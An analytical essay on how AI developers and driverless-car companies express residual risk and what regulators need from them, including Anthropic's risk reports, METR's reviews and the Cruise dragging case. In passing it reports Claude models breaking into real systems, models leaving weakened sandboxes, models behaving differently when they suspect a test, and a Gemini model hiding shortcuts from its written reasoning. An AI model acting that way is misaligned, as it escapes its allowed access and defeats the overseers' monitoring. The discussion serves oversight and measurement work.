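A regulator can set a maximum speed for robotaxis outside a school because people understand how collisions there happen and have recorded many of them. Developers of general-purpose language models have no such record for the harms that worry them most, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or secretly working against the company that runs it. They usually state the remaining risk in words, as "low" or "very low", at the end of a written argument.

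A clean record can prove little here. If language models have been in wide use for four years without causing a catastrophe, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in any given year would be 53% (1 − e^(−0.75)). Waymo has a similar problem in Atlanta but can solve it by driving more miles. The developer of a language model would have to wait decades, and by then it would be running different models.

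If a developer still asked its experts for a number and they answered 0.3%, readers might take it for a measurement like Waymo's crash rate, even though another group of experts could just as reasonably have answered 0.01% or 5%. A word such as "low" is at least recognisable as a judgement. Critics can also see from the accompanying argument which assumptions to challenge, much as they can with a safety case for a car.

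A good example is the *Risk Report* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in August 2026. Part of it deals with misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic divides the case into eight claims. The third is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. It rates each of these as showing only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The sixth claim is that if the misalignment did exist, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm.

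Four modest pieces of evidence may not add up to "very unlikely" if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each would miss a dangerous model 30% of the time. If they fail independently, all four would miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴), but if they share a weakness, that figure could be nearly 30%. One possible shared weakness is that a model may recognise when it is being tested, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument.

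### How Anthropic's verdict changed

Anthropic has changed its verdict on misalignment once since October 2025. That month Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in a pilot report for the company, concluded that its models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions. Anthropic used almost the same words in February 2026. In April, it called the risk from its new Mythos Preview model "very low, but higher than for previous models", and disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. If "very low" covers everything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, for example, a risk can grow almost tenfold and still be called "very low".

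The system card for the next model, Claude Mythos 5, at first called the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on June 25. Less than two months later, the company adopted "low" deliberately.

Anthropic changed its verdict because of a series of cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic said the new verdict reflected its "increased uncertainty" after the incidents, which is different from finding that the models had become more dangerous. One company might be confident that a risk is 1 in 1,000, while another thinks it could be anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. Both might call the risk "low", but a regulator should treat them differently, because the second company has much more to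 learn before anyone relies on its verdict.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have got online. That search missed some relevant transcripts, including the one containing the fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

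These searches give very different rates. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. Anthropic gave the 481 million figure to show how widely it had searched, but a reader could easily mistake it for the number of transcripts in which an incident could have happened. An automatic first pass flagged only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for a closer look, so most of the rest probably came from work in which the model had no way to reach a real system. Including those transcripts lowers the calculated rate even though the risk is the same.

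### How OpenAI and Google word theirs

OpenAI's most prominent ratings describe what a model could do, not the risk that remains after safeguards. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It then has to judge, also in words, whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

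OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that its own results support the rating. This "Critical" and another company's "low" measure different things, and both could be true of the same model if its safeguards were good enough. Someone who reads only the two words might still conclude that the "low" model is much safer.

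Google defines "critical capability levels" (CCLs), at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the levels for accelerating and for automating AI research both as "CCL not reached".

| Developer | Recent wording | What it describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | "low" risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment | risk that remains with safeguards in place |
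| OpenAI | "Critical" in cybersecurity | capability before safeguards |
| Google | "CCL not reached" for AI research | whether capability has passed a threshold |

A threshold is easier to act on than a word such as "low", because the developer can decide beforehand what it will do when a model crosses it. But "not reached" doesn't distinguish a model just short of the threshold from one nowhere near it. To fill this gap, FutureSearch estimates a chance of about 31% that Google will report a crossing before the end of 2027, and considers Google well short of the levels that would trigger an alert.

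Anthropic uses thresholds alongside its verdicts. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. The model's weaknesses, however, limit how far it can replace scarce human experts.

It's often unclear what evidence would change such a decision. In one test for the later Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees but asks what higher number would have crossed it. Mowshowitz calls these marginal assessments "a function of vibes", but says they usually lead to good decisions. The criticism is fair. If a developer states before the test what result would cross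 the threshold, it can't change that number afterwards.

### What a test percentage counts

System cards contain many numbers, but most are shares of test scenarios. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported one of the better-known results in November. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that a model isn't supposed to leave, and counted how often its models used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios and Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

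That is a relative reduction of 92%, but the denominator is scenarios that Anthropic's testers wrote to tempt the model. If people use the model for a million tasks, the 3.1% does not mean that it will leave its sandbox 31,000 times. The number to expect is

tasks × share of tasks that resemble the test × failure rate in such tasks.

If 1 task in 10,000 resembles the test, the model would leave its sandbox about 3 times in a million tasks. If 1 in 100 does, the figure would be about 310. Anthropic could estimate that share from its records of how people use its models, and the estimate would be more useful to a regulator than another decimal place on the 3.1%.

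The choice of comparison also affects how big the improvement looks. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released less than two months earlier, left the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios. Anthropic would need about 60,000 independent scenarios for each model to show that the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% isn't due to chance. So "fewer sandbox escapes" fairly describes the change since Mythos 5, but the result shows no clear progress since Opus 5.5.

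Residual risk also depends on safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The two products can therefore have different residual risks, even though a test of the underlying model would give the same result for both.

### When the model suspects a test

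A language model could behave more carefully than usual if it recognises that it is being tested, as a driver might with an examiner in the car. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in pre-release tests, a version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model may consider that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. Anthropic tried to measure whether this awareness affected behaviour by examining the model's internal activity during an automated audit. In 43% of transcripts, the evidence linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for the older Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction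 of the effect on the model's behaviour.

Without that estimate, even a very low failure rate is hard to interpret. Suppose a model fails in 3.1% of scenarios and suspects a test in 96% of them. If it fails equally often whether or not it suspects a test, its failure rate in unsuspecting use is also 3.1%. But if all its failures happened in the 4% of scenarios in which it suspected nothing, it failed in 78% of those (3.1 ÷ 4). This example illustrates how far the headline figure could be from the failure rate in unsuspecting use, but it isn't an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because the two percentages come from different tests.

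A test could also overstate the danger of a model that knows its work is real. In the four hacking incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation, and a model that believes nothing is real may be more willing to break into systems. A developer should therefore report the failure rate separately for cases where the model suspected a test and cases where it didn't, and give the number of each.

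A failure rate can also fall because the failures become harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google published both figures to illustrate why it doesn't normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. If Google had published only the 61% fall, the figure would have been accurate, but readers would probably have thought the model had become more honest.

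### Small percentages at large scale

If a safeguard has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After 459 attempts, that chance exceeds 99%. A safeguard that works 99% of the time can therefore be adequate against a user who asks for something dangerous once by accident, but weak against someone who keeps trying. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the safeguard always fails on 1% of requests and never fails on the other 99%, repeating the same request 100 times leaves the chance at 1%. A developer that reports a failure rate per attempt should also report how the chance of failure changes over repeated attempts.

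A small percentage of ChatGPT's users can be a large number of people. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. By September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion, so if the percentages had stayed the same, the number of people in each group would have grown by about half.

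| Signs in conversations | Per 10,000 weekly users | Among 800 million | Among 1.2 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 7 | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 15 | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

These figures count people who may be in danger, not people ChatGPT has harmed. Nobody can tell from them whether ChatGPT's users are in crisis more often than other people, or whether the chatbot left them better or worse off. To judge residual risk, a regulator would need to know how often ChatGPT responded badly.

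In OpenAI's test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated model responded as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million users gives 108,000 people a week. That probably overestimates how many users got a bad answer to such a message, because OpenAI chose hard conversations for the test. It also isn't a count of injuries, since an answer can fall short of OpenAI's standard without hurting anybody. Even a far smaller number could justify a great deal of work.

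### How people read probability words

When developers avoid numbers, readers supply their own. The best evidence on this comes from the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, who studied the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The panel gives its probability words fixed meanings. For example, "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" means one below 10%.

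In 2009, Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked 223 people what probabilities the panel's sentences conveyed. The answers varied widely and tended towards 50%. People took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the panel intended, and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. Their answers also depended partly on their politics and their beliefs about climate change. Budescu and colleagues found the same tendency towards 50% in a 2014 study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries.

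Giving readers the panel's definitions in a separate table did not solve the problem. Putting the range next to the word each time, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", helped more. People's answers moved closer to the intended meanings, and they distinguished better between the words.

The errors can be much larger for rare events. In 2004, Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry asked patients taking statins how likely they were to get pancreatitis from the drug. Those who read that this side effect was "rare" put the chance at 18% on average, about 450 times the true figure of 0.04%. Those who read the number also overestimated the chance, but their average was about 2%. A developer who writes "very low" to avoid false precision may therefore alarm some readers far more than a number would.

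Specialists also disagree about what such words mean. In 1951, the CIA's Sherman Kent helped write an estimate that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia. Kent had meant a chance of about 65 percent. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what chance they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

Anthropic's misalignment argument shows how these differences build up. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 10%, the top of the IPCC's range, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean 60%, so that the chance of unmitigated harm is 10% × 40%, or 4%. Another reader who takes the same phrases to mean 0.5% and 80% gets 0.5% × 20%, or 0.1%. Both could accept every step of the argument and still disagree by a factor of 40 on the result. Readers can see from the argument where the uncertainty comes from, but they can't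 tell how large it is unless the words have agreed ranges.

The word "low" is also a problem because how low a risk needs to be depends on the harm. A 1% chance of rain is low, but a 1% yearly chance of an event that kills a million people means 10,000 expected deaths a year, which few regulators would accept from any other industry. A developer that calls a catastrophic risk low is therefore judging both how likely the harm is and how much risk people should tolerate.

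### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has checked Anthropic's arguments about automated research. The worry is that AI could speed up its own development until new dangers arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them.

Anthropic concluded in a February 2026 report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

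This supports written arguments, because nobody could have noticed from a one-word verdict that an answer was missing. It also shows that a correct verdict can rest on a poor argument, which is a reason not to trust the next verdict from the same method.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company added that exceeding 2 overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

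Both phrases accurately describe 1.97, but the first frames a threshold as close or already crossed, and the second frames it as still ahead. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low. But METR thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So the public report understated the acceleration, even though its overall verdict was probably right.

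METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how uncertain the figure itself is. Most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A threshold of 2 is near the middle of these ranges, so "not yet" was more definite than the evidence allowed.

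The definition of the threshold matters as well. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 system card in September that its measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in speed by October. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI alone would then have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. By the same split, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate before AI alone had doubled it. Readers who overlook "AI-attributable" could think that METR and Anthropic disagree more than they do.

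Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not change the position either, and Mowshowitz objected. The company released the model on November 9 and said the next day, in an amended securities filing, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers both expected and observed acceleration, but an investor reading the filing and a reader of the system card could have formed quite different impressions.

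Outside reviews also have limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. It also had the right to veto publication of an October review of the misalignment argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, note that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. But they relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so they could test its reasoning much better than its facts.

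### Numerical estimates in bands

Other industries estimate the probability of disasters that have rarely or never happened. In probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind a 1975 US study of reactor safety, engineers divide a possible accident into steps, estimate the chance of each, and combine the estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers do the same. Assessors would trace how a feature of a model could lead to harm in society, rate the likelihood and severity of each path, and record their evidence and assumptions. A report card would then combine the results.

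Wisakanto and colleagues accept that exact probabilities would be misleading when there is little or no history, so they ask for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if someone attempts an attack with a model's help, the safeguards fail, and the attack succeeds.

| Step | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone makes a serious attempt this year | 10% | 100% |
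| The safeguards fail | 1% | 10% |
| The attack then causes a catastrophe | 0.1% | 1% |
| All three | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |

A range this wide would be useless for setting an insurance premium. But if the catastrophe killed a million people, the expected number of deaths would be between 1 and 1,000 a year, and a regulator would probably want to know that the upper figure was possible, which the word "low" would not convey. The table, unlike the word, also shows that all three estimates are equally uncertain, so research that narrowed any one of them to a single value would shrink the final range by a factor of ten.

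The reply is that AI systems don't meet the assumptions that make the method work for machines. An engineer can measure how often a valve sticks and calculate how often two will stick at the same time. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates. Developers also keep changing the models, and a model may fail in ways that no one had put on the diagram. The total leaves out any failure path the assessors didn't think of, so it can look complete even when its largest term is missing.

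That objection is serious, but it also applies to verdicts in words. Anthropic's seventh claim in the August report is that its "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that it has not missed an important path. If that claim is wrong, "low" is as mistaken as any number would be. False precision is a good argument against a point estimate such as 0.3%, but a much weaker one against a wide range such as "between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000".

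Bands also don't remove bias. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that people in organisations tend to underestimate risks, partly out of optimism and partly because a high rating can delay a product. An early estimate can also anchor later ones. They propose breaking the assessment into 64 checkable factors. For instance, a company would ask whether anyone has tested a system for bias and how often bias has caused incidents before, instead of asking staff how likely such an incident is. This makes the rating easier to audit, although someone still has to decide how much each factor counts.

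*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) compares a good assessment to a medical examination, in which a doctor both asks how the patient feels and orders blood tests. It calls for standard measurements to complement written assessments and sets conditions for them, such as giving the same result when the system hasn't changed and measuring what they are meant to measure. Google's count of openly discussed shortcuts would fail the second condition, and sandbox tests might fail it too if a model behaves differently when its situation looks like a test.

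Exact numbers may be most useful for the events that come before a catastrophe, because those happen often enough for someone to check the forecasts. Nobody can check an estimated yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 within a regulator's career. But Anthropic could forecast how many times its models will gain unauthorised access to a real system in the next year, or give a probability that METR will estimate Anthropic's acceleration at above 2.5. If a company's forecasts of such events proved accurate, regulators would have some reason to believe the company when it called the larger risk "low".

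## The case for giving regulators the records

The public report described a figure of 1.97 as "not yet by a factor of 2". METR could tell that this was generous because Anthropic had shown it the private figures, but an official who read only the public report could not. Some critics conclude that a company that profits from an AI system shouldn't choose how to summarise the system's failures. They want companies to give regulators incident and exposure data in a common form, so that the regulators can calculate the rates themselves.

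Regulators need the records even if companies are honest. Tesla's five-second rule for attributing a crash to FSD and NHTSA's 30-second rule are both defensible, but a company that makes every such choice itself can end up with a flattering total that nobody can compare with the total of a company that chose differently. A regulator with the underlying reports can apply one rule to every company.

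### What the Standing General Order collects

The closest thing the US has to such a system is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect that June. It requires companies to report certain crashes on public roads if their system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covers both robotaxis and systems that a person supervises, such as Tesla's.

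A company has five days to report a crash in which somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle had to be towed. Companies report less serious crashes monthly, and only for automated driving. They report these if the expected damage is more than $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

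The 2025 amendment ended the requirement to report many minor crashes, especially those in which another driver bumped into a stationary robotaxi. It also extended the deadline for reporting the worst crashes from one day to five, and ended most duplicate reports. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports instead of 31,319. The new total is about the work of ten full-time employees for the whole industry.

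NHTSA dropped minor crashes from its reporting requirements because they seldom led to an investigation. That is sensible for an agency looking for defects, but it means a fall in reports after June 2025 could come from the new rules rather than safer cars.

The order works well for alerting NHTSA to crashes. Before 2021, the agency heard about these crashes from journalists, the police or companies that chose to contact it. From June to December 2025, it received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving and 787 involving supervised systems, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). By July 2026, the agency's follow-up had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls.

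### The missing miles

The order requires companies to report their crashes, but not how many miles their vehicles drove or whether a person was driving for those miles. As IIHS points out, only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The institute could therefore calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

In the same data, IIHS found ten crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, that were serious enough to report to the police. Human drivers would have had ten such crashes in about 2.5 million miles. Zoox's crash rate was therefore half the human rate if it drove 5 million miles, and double if it drove 1.25 million. The federal crash reports can't show which is closer to the truth. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says the present system isn't good enough for continuously monitoring a large expansion.

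In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage to its order. It described the order as an "early-warning mechanism", not a way to produce comparison scorecards, and said that collecting mileage would change the order's focus and burden. The agency can still ask for mileage when it investigates a company.

That answer is reasonable for a defect that a single crash can reveal, such as a car that doesn't recognise a fire engine. It is much weaker for a system that is slightly worse than people at everything. No single crash would look strange enough to prompt an investigation, so NHTSA might never ask for the mileage data that would reveal the problem. The burden of reporting mileage also seems small, since a company that charges for rides presumably knows how far its cars have driven.

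The order expires in April 2028. NHTSA is writing a rule to make it permanent, but had not published a proposal by the end of July 2026. According to an earlier outline quoted in Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, the agency would consider requiring reports of fleet sizes and vehicle miles, so mileage reporting might still become compulsory.

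NHTSA has also dropped a plan that might have produced better data. In January 2025, it proposed AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme for automated vehicles, and it formally withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Two days earlier, the US had voted for a global regulation on automated driving that covers monitoring after deployment, but NHTSA would have to write its own rule before that regulation bound American companies.

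### California's rules and the end of disengagement reports

California now collects records that the federal government doesn't. The California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text* requires companies with a deployment permit to report every quarter the miles each vehicle drives in autonomous mode. They must also send the department their full federal report on every crash in the state, and report each time a driverless car gets stuck and needs someone to move it. The state approved the rules in April 2026, so the first mileage reports were probably due at the end of September.

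With these records, the department can calculate a crash rate for each company in California. It can't yet fairly compare those rates with human drivers', because the rules mention only a total for each vehicle, not the streets it drove on. The choice of streets can more than triple the human benchmark, as it does in San Francisco.

For about a decade, California required companies testing driverless cars to report the miles they drove and every disengagement, meaning every time the car left autonomous mode because the technology failed or the test driver took over for safety. The figures misled people even with the mileage included. Journalists divided the miles by the disengagements and ranked the companies.

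In the reports for 2019, the Chinese technology company Baidu had 6 disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo had 110 in about 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,219. With only 6 events, the 95% confidence interval for Baidu's figure runs from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles, so Baidu's lead could easily have been chance.

The main problem is that the count of takeovers depends on the test driver as well as the car, and more data would not have fixed that. A nervous driver who takes over at every awkward junction makes the software look bad. A company could improve its score by testing on empty roads. It could also tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

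The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reports included precautionary and routine interventions, and that it no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety. In tests with a driver on board, companies now report only takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation of the system. In driverless tests, they report cars that get stuck.

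Companies also have to report hard braking during tests. The department defines this as slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles an hour), while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour. It added the speed-limit condition after companies warned that it would otherwise collect many reports of harmless manoeuvres and mislead the public.

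These measures are better, but they still have gaps. If the software does the wrong thing with high confidence, as Waymo's did with school buses, the company might decide that nothing malfunctioned. The limit of 35 miles an hour also leaves out streets like the one in Santa Monica where a Waymo hit a child. The department can learn of some of these cases from the police, who since July 2026 have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must forward the notice to the department within 72 hours.

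### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to prosecutors, the robotaxi ran over her and stopped, but didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (Local News Matters, *Cruise fined $500K for filing false report about driverless car*, 2024).

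Cruise's car did not cause the accident, as E&E News noted, and a human driver might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian either. But few people would have driven off with her under the car. The dragging was therefore what regulators most needed to know about, and Cruise didn't tell them about it.

Cruise did not mention the dragging when it spoke to NHTSA the day after the crash, or in the written report it then filed as the Standing General Order required, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). The California DMV said that Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped. The department learned from another government agency that the car had moved again, and received the complete footage about ten days after the crash.

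A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate gave a somewhat different account. It found that Cruise's staff had meant to play the whole video rather than describe what it showed, but that a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it. Even on this account, the staff knew about the dragging and didn't mention it. So a company has to point out what matters in the raw material as well as hand it over.

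The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise replaced much of its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its staff.

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California DMV, October 2023 | suspension of driverless permits | unsafe operation and misrepresented safety information |
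| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 | incomplete information about the crash |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | reports that left out the dragging |
| Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000 | a false record meant to influence a federal investigation |

The last penalty was part of a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors won't pursue the charge if Cruise keeps to the terms. These include cooperating with further investigations and sending prosecutors annual reports, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. The prosecutor Martha Boersch said companies that want to put driverless cars on public streets must be "fully truthful" with regulators (Claims Journal, 2024).

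Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing its permits cost far more. In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

### Why a good average could not replace the missing detail

Shortly before the October crash, Cruise had reported 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in its first million driverless miles. Even if that figure was right, it didn't cover what the cars did after hitting somebody. The October crash counts as one crash whether or not the car dragged anyone, so Cruise could have left out the dragging without changing its crash rate.

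The detail mattered because every car in the fleet ran the same software. In November 2023, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behaved after a collision. It estimated that without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Cruise estimated that a crash of this kind would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It had driven only about 5 million driverless miles, so it could easily have had no such crash, and its average would have looked just as good. At the estimated rate, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's now does, would have one every 2.5 to 25 weeks. Even the low end of the estimate, one in 100 million miles, is close to Waymo's present rate for all serious crashes combined.

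Regulators could find this fault from one honest description of one crash. If they had received only counts and miles, they couldn't have found it until the fleet was much larger and more people had been hurt. The written account of each serious incident is therefore as important as the rate.

California's current rules may not fully solve this either. Companies must store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, but the dragging happened afterwards. The department can ask for more data, but only if it knows there is something to ask about.

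### Reporting duties for general-purpose models

Developers of language models have fewer duties, and those duties are newer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company.

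New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours after a developer determines that one has occurred, and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show they comply, sets deadlines for these reports that depend on the harm.

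| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | in force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | duty since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

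Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code, and Meta has refused to. A separate EU duty covers incidents with high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. That duty will probably have little effect before December 2027, when the postponed rules for most of those systems begin to apply.

Under SB 53, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has begun. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems would probably not have counted as critical safety incidents, unless they involved such deception. Without a required report, regulators would have had to rely on Anthropic's decision to publish them. NHTSA has the same gap because it declined to collect near misses, on the grounds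 that doing so would increase the burden on companies.

The Code of Practice goes a little further and asks companies to include related patterns they have noticed, such as data on near misses, in their reports on serious incidents. But none of the three sets of rules requires a developer to report how many conversations or tasks its models handled. California will publish anonymised summaries of its incident reports every year from 2027, but without those usage figures, readers will be able to count the incidents and not calculate a rate.

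### Why a rising count may not mean rising danger

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026), Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. Reported incidents are the product of three things:

exposure × failure rate × share of failures that someone reports.

The invented figures below show four ways in which 200 reported incidents in one year could become 400 in the next.

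| | Conversations | Failures per million | Share reported | Reported incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 100 million | 10 | 20% | 200 |
| More use | 200 million | 10 | 20% | 400 |
| Better reporting | 100 million | 10 | 40% | 400 |
| A more dangerous system | 100 million | 20 | 20% | 400 |
| A safer system, with more use and better reporting | 200 million | 5 | 40% | 400 |

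In the last row, the system's failure rate has halved while the number of reported incidents has doubled from 200 to 400. A regulator who saw only the incident counts might tighten the rules on a developer that had just made its system safer. Conversely, a steady count would look reassuring even if people were using the system less and it was failing more often per use.

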